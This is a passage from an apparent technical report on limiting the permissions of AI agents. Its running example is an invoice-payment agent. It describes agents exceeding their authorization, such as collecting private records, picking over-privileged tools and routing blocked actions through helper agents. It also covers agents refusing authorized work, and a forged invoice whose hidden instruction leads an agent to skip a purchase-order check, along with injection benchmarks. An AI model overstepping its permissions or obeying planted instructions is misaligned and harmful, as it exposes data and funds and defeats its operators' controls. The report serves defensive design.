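The agent follows the forged invoice's hidden instruction to skip the purchase-order check and immediately proposes a draft for €4,900, which the order rule blocks. If the agent then reads the purchase orders and finds none for €4,900 from that supplier, the argument rule blocks the next attempt. A forger who knows about a real open order for €4,900 can get past both rules, but the money goes to the real supplier's bank account. When the real invoice arrives, the limit of one draft per order prevents a second payment.

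The same limit stops the agent from paying last week's order again, provided the count is kept from one week to the next. Many agent designs keep records only for the current session. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests one such design and lists attacks spread over several sessions as a known limitation. The company should therefore keep the count in its payment system, where a new session can't reset it.

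The policy would still allow the agent to send the accounts team a false message that an invoice is approved, because the tool and the recipient are both permitted. The company could restrict the agent to a few prepared messages, but the agent would then be less useful when an invoice has an unusual problem.

### Forty drafts of €4,900

Suppose an employee in purchasing splits a €196,000 purchase into forty orders of €4,900 to avoid the sign-off on large payments. The supplier sends forty matching invoices. Every draft passes the €5,000 rule, matches its own purchase order and is the first for that order. Without a daily limit, the nightly run would pay the full €196,000.

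With the limit, and no other drafts that day, the first four drafts of €4,900 bring the running total to €19,600. The fifth would bring it to €24,500, so the enforcement point blocks it and a manager receives a request for approval. The company can lose at most €19,600 that night, and the manager has a chance to notice that the amounts are identical.

Auth0's refund example has the same gap, because its condition checks each refund against the limit separately. Forty refunds of $50 would all pass, even though they total $2,000 and Auth0 would ask a person to approve a single refund of that amount.

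A daily limit mainly gives the company time to investigate. At four drafts a day, the same forty payments would go through in ten days if nobody investigated. A monthly limit for each supplier would slow the payments further. The daily limit also affects honest suppliers, since a €3,200 invoice that arrives after the fourth draft has to wait for approval. The company has to base the daily limit on its normal daily payments and accept some interruptions.

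It can also warn people before the limit is reached. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) gives rules for capping what employees spend on AI models. Each rule has a threshold, a period and a set of actions, such as a warning email at 90% of the allowance and a block at 100%. Under the same rule, the warning for the invoice limit would go out at €18,000, when the fourth draft passes. These rules are on by default, because otherwise someone could forget to enable a cap and not notice that it was off.

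The enforcement point has to count correctly when several agents work at once. Suppose the day's drafts total €14,700 and two copies of the invoice agent each propose another for €4,900 at the same moment. Each check computes a new total of €19,600 and allows the draft, so the real total becomes €24,500. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. The first request then reserves €4,900, which leaves too little for the second.

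A reservation also needs a rule for failures. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) releases the reserved amount if an operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. That paper applies such budgets to computing resources, but the same caution suits payments, because the draft may already exist after a timeout. Ordinary software can retry with the same identifier, so the payment system recognizes the repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead change its plan and retry with different arguments or another tool, so the identifier no longer matches.

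### Legitimate steps the policy leaves out

The policy for the invoice agent will fail the first time a supplier delivers half an order and bills for half. The invoice is correct, but its amount doesn't match the purchase order. Even if the policy allowed that mismatch, the one-draft rule would block the invoice for the second half. An experienced clerk would know about part deliveries, but for less routine work, it may be impossible to list the necessary steps in advance.

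In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants an agent to answer an email by sending back a particular file, which is stored on a cloud drive. The first plan may leave out the search for that file, and if the search is then forbidden, the agent can't finish. ToolFence sends the missing permission to a separate language model, which judges whether the user's request needs it. If the model agrees, the ordinary checks still apply to each use of the new permission. This lets more work continue, but access then depends partly on a model's judgment. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access first, then asking for separate approval if it needs more. Their approach seems safer for payments, since a person can recognize a partial delivery and the delay is usually tolerable.

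Muruaga measured how much such restrictions can reduce the useful work an agent completes. His system limits agents to a declared purpose, forbids certain combinations of actions, and requires approval for high-impact actions. He ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of an AgentDojo task with a planted attack. The agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when every request for approval counted as a refusal, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. In banking, the rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

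### Keeping the policy current

Thomas and Sandhu expected task-based permissions to reduce administrative work because the system would switch them on and off automatically. This saves administrators from adjusting individual permissions, but someone still has to describe the workflow and revise the description when the work changes.

A company may not need to write many rules. Muruaga needed three to nine forbidden pairs of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside the company, for each area of work. Some areas also needed up to eight rules for longer sequences. The number of rules depends on how many outcomes the company wants to prevent, so adding tools doesn't necessarily add rules. *NOMOS* requires more preparation. Its rules for three areas of customer service use 34 named conditions, and a person supplies the code that tests each condition, the tools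 that can satisfy it and the arguments it examines.

Writing a complete set of rules is harder than keeping it short. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, Muruaga's full set of rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one forbidden pair from the rules let 39.9% of the attempts succeed. A company wouldn't have a list of the attacks it could use to find the missing pair.

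Even a complete policy can become outdated when the tools change. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewed approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its definition, because either can expand what an agent may do without changing the agent itself. Suppose the payment system's supplier adds a "pay now" option to the tool that creates drafts. The tool keeps its name, and the invoice policy still checks the supplier and the amount, but the agent can now pay within seconds, so accounts would have no chance to stop the payment before the nightly run.

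### Work split across agents

If the invoice agent hands its work to four helpers, each with a daily limit of €20,000, each helper can create four drafts of €4,900 without exceeding its limit, for a total of €78,400. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that prevents this by subtracting each helper's allowance from that of the agent that called it. The invoice agent could then give each helper €5,000 of its own €20,000, leaving itself nothing. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper minus €5,000 would have raised the invoice agent's allowance to €25,000. The next version fixed this.

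Agents can also easily split a forbidden combination of permissions between them. One agent can read a confidential file and ask another to send the contents. The design in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) marks each session according to whether it has involved untrusted input, sensitive data, or a way to send data out or change something. No session may involve all three. Helper agents inherit the marks, which remain even after an agent gives up the permission that caused them. This resembles dynamic separation of duty, but it also accounts for what an agent may remember. The marks can't be carried over when an agent passes data to an unrelated party.

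Giving agents different tools doesn't guarantee that they make separate decisions. In a demonstration from *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), a coordinating agent may ask an "invoice clerk" agent for help but may not use the clerk's tool. The system refuses the coordinator's direct call to the tool, but a request to the clerk produces one entry in the invoice register. The demonstration used scripted decisions to show that the restriction works. The coordinator can still cause an entry by asking the clerk, so the separation protects the register only if the clerk can recognize and refuse a bad request.

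### Permitted steps that expose data

An agent can follow an approved workflow and still read far more than it needs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. Although nobody has attacked it and it already has the contact details, the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

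Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authorization. They tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90% of their runs but overstepped in 43% to 61%, mostly by collecting too much data. The Llama models overstepped in fewer than 18% of runs but completed much less of the work. Because every task included a tempting shortcut, these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Some overstepping may also have been hard to avoid. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished without overstepping, but people who checked a sample of 20 judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%.

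The invoice agent needs to read past payments to avoid paying twice. The policy doesn't limit which payments it can read, so the agent could see the company's payments to every supplier. It could then include some of them in a message to the accounts team, some of whom may not be allowed to see them. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives a similar case in which one agent obtains payment results and a later one sends them to an outside service. Each action may look reasonable when viewed on its own.

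A row rule that returns only the current supplier's payment records would prevent most of this, and information-flow control could restrict where those records go next. Cumulative limits help less, because there is no unit like the euro for adding up what an agent has learned from several sources. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of access controls on whether they limit the combined use of information to what a task requires, and none provided more than partial coverage.

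### Data-scoped and workflow-level rules compared

The invoice company needs both kinds of rule, and they fail in different places:

| | Data-scoped rules | Workflow-level rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | the identity, the data requested, and whether the request is to read or write | the tool and its arguments, earlier steps, running totals and approvals |
| What they stop | reading the payroll; changing a supplier's bank details | a draft without a matching order; a second draft for the same order; the fifth €4,900 draft in a day |
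| What they miss | a permitted write that starts a payment; small writes that add up to a large sum | excessive reading with a permitted tool; a misleading message to an approved recipient; fraud spread over many days |
| What they cost to maintain | updates when tables, roles or the sensitivity of data change; one rule can serve many workflows | updates when steps, tools or business limits change; usually a separate policy for each workflow, plus a shared record of totals |

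## Deriving the smallest set of permissions from a task

A person can list the invoice agent's seven operations by hand, but a company whose agents do hundreds of different jobs needs a method that takes less work. Researchers have tried deriving the lists from the wording of a request, the agent's plan, trial runs with some tools missing, and written procedures.

### Excess grants and missing grants

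Xu (2026) states the problem formally in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. T is the set of operations a task involves, F is a grant (a set of permissions), and A(F) is the set of operations the grant allows. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), meaning it covers the whole task. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows a proper subset of A(F).

Nobody knows an agent's T before the run, so the company can only ask for a good chance of success:

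```
minimize A(F)   subject to   P(success | task, F) ≥ 1 − ε
```

Here ε is the failure rate the company will accept. Even a perfect solution would minimize only permission, not authority, because A(F) leaves out the nightly run that pays the drafts.

An excess grant is a permission the task doesn't need, and a missing grant is a needed permission that the agent doesn't get. Suppose a method reads the clerk's request to deal with the morning's invoices and returns seven operations, six of them correct. The seventh, sending mail outside the company, sounds like part of dealing with invoices but is an excess grant. The method also leaves out reading past payments, a missing grant, which the task needs but isn't in the request.

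With the excess grant, an instruction hidden in an invoice could cause the agent to send supplier records to a stranger. The missing grant may be harder to notice. If the company enforces its rule that the agent must check past payments first, the run stops and someone complains. If it doesn't, the agent matches the invoice to its order, creates a draft and appears to have succeeded, and nobody notices the mistake until a supplier bills twice.

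Some tasks also have no single smallest grant. Xu checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their cloud services. About 30% to 33% of tasks built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those built from Google's, had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. For example, an agent can read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some methods that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. A company would choose the second if it were worried about damage, but might choose the first if it were worried about leaks.

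Ranking permissions by level often doesn't settle such cases. Microsoft's four-level scale gave both options the same level in 67.4% of these pairs in one of its two main authorization modes and 74.4% in the other. In one pair with matching levels, the first permission reached 355 endpoints and the second reached 11. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face this choice. But software that returns a single minimum has sometimes chosen between different risks without showing the alternatives. Xu suggests showing them to whoever approves the grant.

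### Predicting permissions from the request

The simplest method takes the text of a task and returns a list of permissions before the agent starts. To test it, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labeled with the minimum permissions the task needed, from a set of 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples in its instructions, and with a simple model based on word frequencies.

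| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an excess grant | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks with a missing grant | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision (share of grants that were needed) | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Average excess risk per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

The last row weights each excess permission from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it is. RoBERTa's excess permissions were less useful to an attacker, but more tasks finished with Haiku.

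Noyan also measured how much access the whole system removed, compared with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions. Giving each department a fixed role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and adding RoBERTa raised this to 84.4%. This large difference supports fitting permissions to tasks instead of job roles. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, and 23% of tasks were missing at least one needed permission. RoBERTa without the roles removed 84.2%, and the last 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the role limit took away a needed permission.

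Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Requiring more confidence before each grant raised RoBERTa's precision to 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission.

Noyan attributes the remaining errors to coarse permissions. A single permission covers reading the database, however sensitive the data, and it accounted for a quarter of the excess grants at the recommended setting. Splitting it might well reduce those excess grants. It is less clear how splitting permissions would fix the missing grants, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

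The system also had a final layer of rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. These rules never removed anything from RoBERTa's lists. When Noyan simulated an attacker bypassing RoBERTa, the rules reduced the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but failed because the department's role contained both. A rule that blocks one permission only after the agent has used the other would avoid most of these failures, though Noyan hasn't tested one.

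Conseca, a 2025 design by Tsai and Bagdasarian, generates a policy for the task from context that the developer trusts. The policy sets conditions on the agent's actions, so it can be more specific than a list of permissions. According to Noyan, Conseca generates its policies as the agent tries to act, whereas RoBERTa fixes the full list at the start. For the invoice agent, trusted context could include the company's purchase orders but not the invoices, which outsiders write.

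*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which applies the same caution to coding agents. CapScope predicts the permissions a task needs before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. The host then checks the prediction and uses it to set a limit on permissions for the whole task. Helper agents can receive only part of what the limit allows. A comment planted in the code can't raise the limit, because the limit is set before the comment is read. However, the prediction can't use anything the agent would learn from the repository, including which files it will have to change.

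### Fitting permissions to a plan or a step

After the agent proposes a plan, MiniScope finds a minimal set of permissions that covers the plan's tool calls and asks the user to approve that set. Xu explains that MiniScope works out which OAuth scopes contain others, then uses an optimization program to choose the combination with the lowest total of assigned weights. If two minimal sets carry different risks, the choice between them depends on those weights.

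Deriving permissions from the agent's plan removes much of the guesswork, because the plan lists the tools the agent intends to use. But the plan itself may be bad. If a hidden instruction has already led the agent to plan an email to a stranger, MiniScope can return the smallest set of permissions for sending it, and the user's approval is then the main protection. An agent would also need a new plan and a new approval if it found out halfway through a task that a supplier had delivered only part of an order.

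*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, addresses OAuth scopes that are too coarse, which can let an agent make any transfer when the user asked only to send $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, submitting a task authorizes only the specific operations the task implies, sometimes called a task slice. This works well for the transfer to Bob, but the clerk's request to deal with the morning's invoices includes no supplier or amount, so its slice would have to specify where those values may come from.

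AgenTRIM further restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. For example, the invoice agent would not see any tool for creating drafts while it reads an attachment. This resembles Thomas and Sandhu's permissions that switch on and off, except that nobody has to write down the steps beforehand.

An agent that doesn't know its plan in advance can usually request permissions one step at a time without ending up with extra ones. In Xu's test of 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables, choosing the least access at each step produced the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. This approach depends on a reliable way to decide what each step needs.

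### Removing tools to see what fails

An agent may use a tool often without needing it. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore test necessity by experiment. Their method needs a set of typical tasks, the agent's tools and a simulated environment that they can reset. It produces a small number of roles, each with its own list of tools:

1. The agent attempts each task with every tool available. PRISM then resets the environment, removes some tools and lets the agent try again.
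2. PRISM trains a model on the results to predict whether a task would succeed with any other set of tools. Trying every set is impossible, since 47 tools have about 140 trillion subsets.
3. It groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role the tools those tasks need.
4. It trims each role further, on the assumption that an attacker will take over whichever tool does the most damage.
5. When a new task arrives, PRISM picks a role from the task's description alone.

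In one case, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all its tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. Success fell to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and to 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command-line tool made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of its runs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs instead. A permission list based on past use would have kept the command-line tool, which can do far more damage than the file-reading tool.

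The main experiment covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from the AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu benchmarks. Luo and colleagues compared PRISM with full access, with roles built from usage records (RoleMiner), and with defences including CaMeL and Progent, which checks tool calls against written policies.

| | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
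| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

The blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from the worst starting point. Luo and colleagues calculate it by following the links through which one tool's output can become another tool's input. PRISM cut this share by more than four fifths without a statistically significant drop in completed tasks. In 486 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 20.5% under Progent and 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed to write something, as the invoice agent's does.

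PRISM's predictions were right 88.7% of the time when it removed only one or two tools, and 81.4% when it kept between 20% and 40% of them. The second figure matters more because PRISM's finished roles kept about 22% of the tools. All four models tested date from 2024. A company would have to repeat the trials with its own model, since the tools an agent can do without depend on how well it finds another way to do the task.

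The method could easily discard the invoice agent's permission to read past payments, which it needs to detect duplicate invoices. Suppose one invoice in 200 is a duplicate. Removing the permission would lower the success rate by only half a percentage point, and 64 trial runs would probably not include any duplicates. The experiment identifies the permissions an agent needs for ordinary work, but many checks in an accounts department exist for rare cases. Someone would have to know to add duplicates to the trials.

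The blast radius has a similar gap because it counts only the agent's own tools. It would include creating a draft but not the nightly run that follows.

### Learning from written procedures

The accounts department's manual probably includes an instruction to check whether an invoice has already been paid. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses instructions like this to teach agents what access to give their helpers. It draws on agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and files for a particular kind of work.

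A language model turns each skill into a concrete task and a step-by-step procedure. A teacher agent follows the procedure, hands some steps to helpers, and specifies which tools and files each helper may use. Another model then checks the result. The 2,871 runs that passed, out of 4,413, became training examples. The examples leave out the procedure, so the trained agent has to work out the right access from the task.

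The tests used ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which an agent assigns work and permissions to helpers. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the larger of two models:

| | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Trained on procedures | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Same method, teacher without the procedure | 53.5% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
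| Same method, runs unchecked | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Trained on Chain-of-Agents data | 48.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| Trained on ToolMind data | 46.5% | 42.3% | 24.1% |

Training on Chain-of-Agents and ToolMind, two existing collections of examples of agents working together and using tools, improved task completion slightly but made permissions less precise, so practice at delegating doesn't by itself teach an agent to limit access. The strongest evidence for procedures is in the third row. When the teacher couldn't see the procedure, the trained agent completed almost as many tasks but lost nearly all of its improvement in file precision.

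In one task, a helper had to examine two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools. The trained model gave it the two images, a file describing them, and one tool for reading.

Precision measures only excess permissions, so an agent could raise it by granting less of everything. The missing permissions would show up only as failed tasks. Task completion rose by 11.6 percentage points, so this is unlikely to be the general explanation for the higher precision. But training also made the model better at the work, which could hide some missing permissions. Even after training, about two fifths of the file access was unnecessary.

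A person could apply the same idea more simply to the invoice agent by marking the operation that each step of the accounts manual requires and comparing the result with PRISM's list. Reading past payments would appear in the manual but not in the experiment, which would be a reason to check again before removing that permission.

### Coding agents that omit and over-grant

Instead of working out the permissions itself, a company could ask a capable model what access it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this approach with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model sees the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and automated tests check whether the task and an attack each succeed under the policy.

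Frontier models often wrote policies that both left out permissions a later step needed and granted access to sensitive files the task never used. A company can't correct this by telling the model to be more generous or more cautious, because either instruction would reduce one error and increase the other. Giving models more time to reason didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some granting too much and others too little.

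Splitting the work into two passes helped more. In the first pass, the model works through the task step by step and lists every permission it might need. In the second, it checks whether each entry is justified and how sensitive it is. For models that tended to grant too little, this improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. The first pass might catch the invoice agent's need to read past payments, because checking them could come up as a step in paying a bill.

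### When several tools would do

Even a sound list of permissions can let an agent use more power than a task needs, because several tools on the list may be able to do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. That figure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment was harder on the agents than the summary suggests.

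Yang and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful. In one, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or it can write directly to the employee database and bypass those steps. Any of the six tools can complete the task, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones counts as a violation.

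So the 30% includes agents that started with the right tool and switched away from it too soon. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more it switched to one after a single failure, and in another 35 it switched after two. Together, these came to just under 10%. GLM-5 also stayed below 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't exceed 7.1% in any area of work. Two small models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%.

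In another respect the test is lenient, because it doesn't count a violation when an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The problem persists in newer models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, FORTIS, that revealed substantial over-privilege across ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

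Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to a Qwen model, it refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, but Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of the scenarios. The company could remove the choice entirely by not giving the agent direct access to the employee database.

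### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes charging agents for the access they hold, so that unnecessary power has a visible cost. An agent starts with a small set of permissions called its baseline. It can borrow more for a limited time, within an outer limit set by its owner, and it pays from a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

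```
cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)
```

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s makes everything more expensive as the session comes closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three present s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

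The proposal's example is a coding agent that has to repair a failing build. The agent already reads public comments, which are untrusted, so borrowing read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it finds the fault and also borrows write access, which raises the cost to 14 units a minute. It finishes in another six minutes and returns both permissions, having spent 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has built the complete system.

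The budget would limit even an agent that ignored the prices. Over any period, the amount of borrowed power multiplied by the time the agent holds it can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any additions the owner approves. The credential issuer enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the agent borrows the same permission across many tasks, the system prompts the owner to decide whether to add it to the baseline.

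The invoice agent would fit this proposal poorly. It reads invoices from outsiders, looks at confidential payment records and makes changes by creating payment drafts. That is the forbidden combination, so the agent could never finish an ordinary invoice without an exception from its owner or a trusted step that cleans the data for a separate session. The weights wouldn't reflect the danger of a payment draft either, since it counts the same as any other write. The proposal acknowledges that its budget limits how long an agent holds power, not how much harm it can do in that time. It recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

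Its central assumption is that agents will choose less privileged access if they can see how much privilege each option carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this on Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models and added a note to each tool's description, for example that it writes data and has a cost of 3 out of 10. In other runs, they told the models to prefer the least powerful tool, combined that instruction with the notes, or added an irrelevant note about response times.

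The price notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the notes about response times did not reduce them. On most models, though, the prices mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the prices with the instruction worked better, and in the best case raised the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. These additions take little effort and are worth making, but even in that best case the model didn't complete almost half the scenarios without a powerful tool, so a company still needs to block the tools it doesn't want the agent to use.

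Someone also has to assign the weights in the notes. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model draft them, and an independent rater agreed with 82% of its classifications. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tool only wrote data or had administrative power.

### False denials

A false denial occurs when the system refuses something the task needs. In Noyan's test, between 11% and 21% of tasks would have run into one under the main settings of the two better models. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would mean 110 to 210 failures or requests for extra access. PRISM asks the user to confirm extra tools in 6.8% of sessions, when it can't decide between two roles. Frequent requests also weaken the protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an AI company whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.

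Comparing task completion before and after a restriction gives only a rough count of false denials. Agents with full access failed about a fifth of the tasks in the PRISM tests, and it is easy to overlook a missing permission among such failures. Some agents also refuse work they have permission to do. *SudoBench* contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request stays the same but the user's or environment's authorization changes, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. Its results show that models need training to reduce failures on the authorized requests as well. When an agent stops, a company should therefore check whether the system denied access or the model refused before granting more permissions.

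The effects of stricter permissions on task success and expense also vary by model. *Permission Denied* (2026) found this when it tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies, which limited their access to the network, files and administrative functions. Switching models is therefore a reason to test the permissions again, even if the tasks stay the same.

### Ambiguous requests

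The tests provide much less evidence about unclear requests. Independent experts who relabelled Noyan's tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original permissions (a kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement). This is good evidence that the labels are sound, but it also means the task descriptions left little room for doubt. Yang and colleagues similarly discarded scenarios if reviewers couldn't tell which tools were more powerful.

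*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 128 requests in which the user's purpose was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk wasn't. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model decides which actions may go ahead. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), most of the actions that went beyond the request received approval, and many that changed something never reached the model that was supposed to check them. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so this doesn't give the error rate for everyday work, but it does suggest that a model asked to set the limits of a vague request will often set them broadly.

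*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if testers write the limits into the request, the agent only has to match its actions against the text, and the test no longer measures whether it can infer those limits. A company wants the work done safely and has no reason to make the agent guess. The clerk's screen could therefore offer "draft payments for matching invoices" and "answer suppliers' questions" as separate choices, each with its own permissions.

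### Manipulated task descriptions

A method that chooses permissions by reading the task description depends on that description being trustworthy. Noyan says that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker has altered the text, and tested it only on 600 legitimate descriptions. Luo and colleagues did test attacks, but the attacks came from data that the agent read after PRISM had chosen its role. The low attack rates therefore don't show what happens when an attacker influences that choice.

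If an incoming email starts the invoice agent's run and the system treats that email as the task description, a stranger can ask for permissions by writing that the job includes changing a supplier's bank details. The company can prevent this by using a fixed description, such as "process one supplier invoice", for every run that starts from the mailbox, so that the email's contents don't affect the permissions.

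## Listing agent accounts and tool credentials, and naming their owners

Before a company can narrow an agent's permissions, someone has to know that the agent exists, which accounts it uses and who is responsible for it. An employee can connect an agent to company systems in an afternoon with a key she already has, without telling the security team. An inventory lists the agents in use and the accounts and credentials each one holds.

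### Where agents leave traces

No single system lists every agent account and credential. Suppose the invoice company's security team is searching for agents and doesn't know the invoice agent exists. The identity provider, which manages the company's accounts and sign-ins, lists a service account that reads the invoice mailbox. It may not list invoice_agent, the account in the payment database, because databases can keep accounts of their own. The OAuth consents show that an administrator allowed some program to read and send mail. A secret store, which protects keys and passwords, holds the database password, and the tool server's configuration lists 40 operations. None of these records shows the nightly run, and the team still has to work out that they all belong to the same agent.

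Each source has its own gaps:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | accounts, groups and sign-ins | accounts and keys that other systems issue; often, which accounts belong to agents |
| Cloud roles | which programs may use which cloud resources | agents outside that cloud; which of several programs used a shared role |
| OAuth consents | programs that people have allowed into mail, files or calendars | access through passwords and static keys |
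| Secret stores | keys, and often which programs fetch them | keys that someone pasted elsewhere |
| Code repositories | agents' code and instructions, and stray keys | agents built in a web form; whether the code still runs |
| Tool-server configurations | the tools that each agent can call | settings on personal laptops; services that act later |
| Network logs | traffic to model providers and tool servers | the purpose of encrypted traffic; agents that run on an outside company's servers |

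Searching only the secret store would miss many keys. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, where many others can read them. A static key also doesn't prove who is using it, so the team may find the payment system's key in a repository and still not know how many programs have a copy.

Agents that run under a person's login are the hardest to find. If an analyst in purchasing installs an agent on her laptop, the identity provider records her account signing in as usual. The network logs show her laptop contacting a model provider, which would look much the same if she were using a chatbot. NIST says that such local agents make it hard to keep a central repository of agent identities. Listing the software on company laptops would help, and so would asking employees which agents they run. Employees are more likely to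 answer honestly if registering an agent is quick and doesn't usually end with someone switching it off.

The team can then match agents to credentials. A credential with no known agent may belong to an unlisted agent or to ordinary software, and any agent left without a known credential is probably using a person's login.

Tool servers need particular attention because employees have so many to choose from. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools. That figure covers published tools, whether or not any company has connected them, and excludes private ones such as a company's own create_draft function. No security team could review that many tools in advance, so it is more practical to list the tools the company has connected, starting with those that take actions.

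### What to record about each agent

A list of account names wouldn't help much when something went wrong at night. The person on duty needs to know what the agent is for, what it can set in motion and whom to call. The invoice agent's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | invoice agent |
| Version | model release of 9 November 2026; instructions, revision 14; tool list, revision 6 |
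| Purpose | prepare payments for suppliers' invoices |
| Owner | Ines Moreau, head of accounts; technical contact: Leo Brandt, finance systems |
| Workflows it may start | pay a supplier's invoice, at a clerk's request or when mail arrives |
| Tools | read mail, attachments, supplier records, purchase orders and past payments; create a payment draft; message the accounts team |
| Credentials | mail token, password for invoice_agent, messaging token; all in the company's secret store |
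| Downstream services | the nightly run, which pays drafts of up to €5,000 through the bank |
| Data reached | invoice mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders, past payments |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Last review | 1 December 2026; removed 33 operations |

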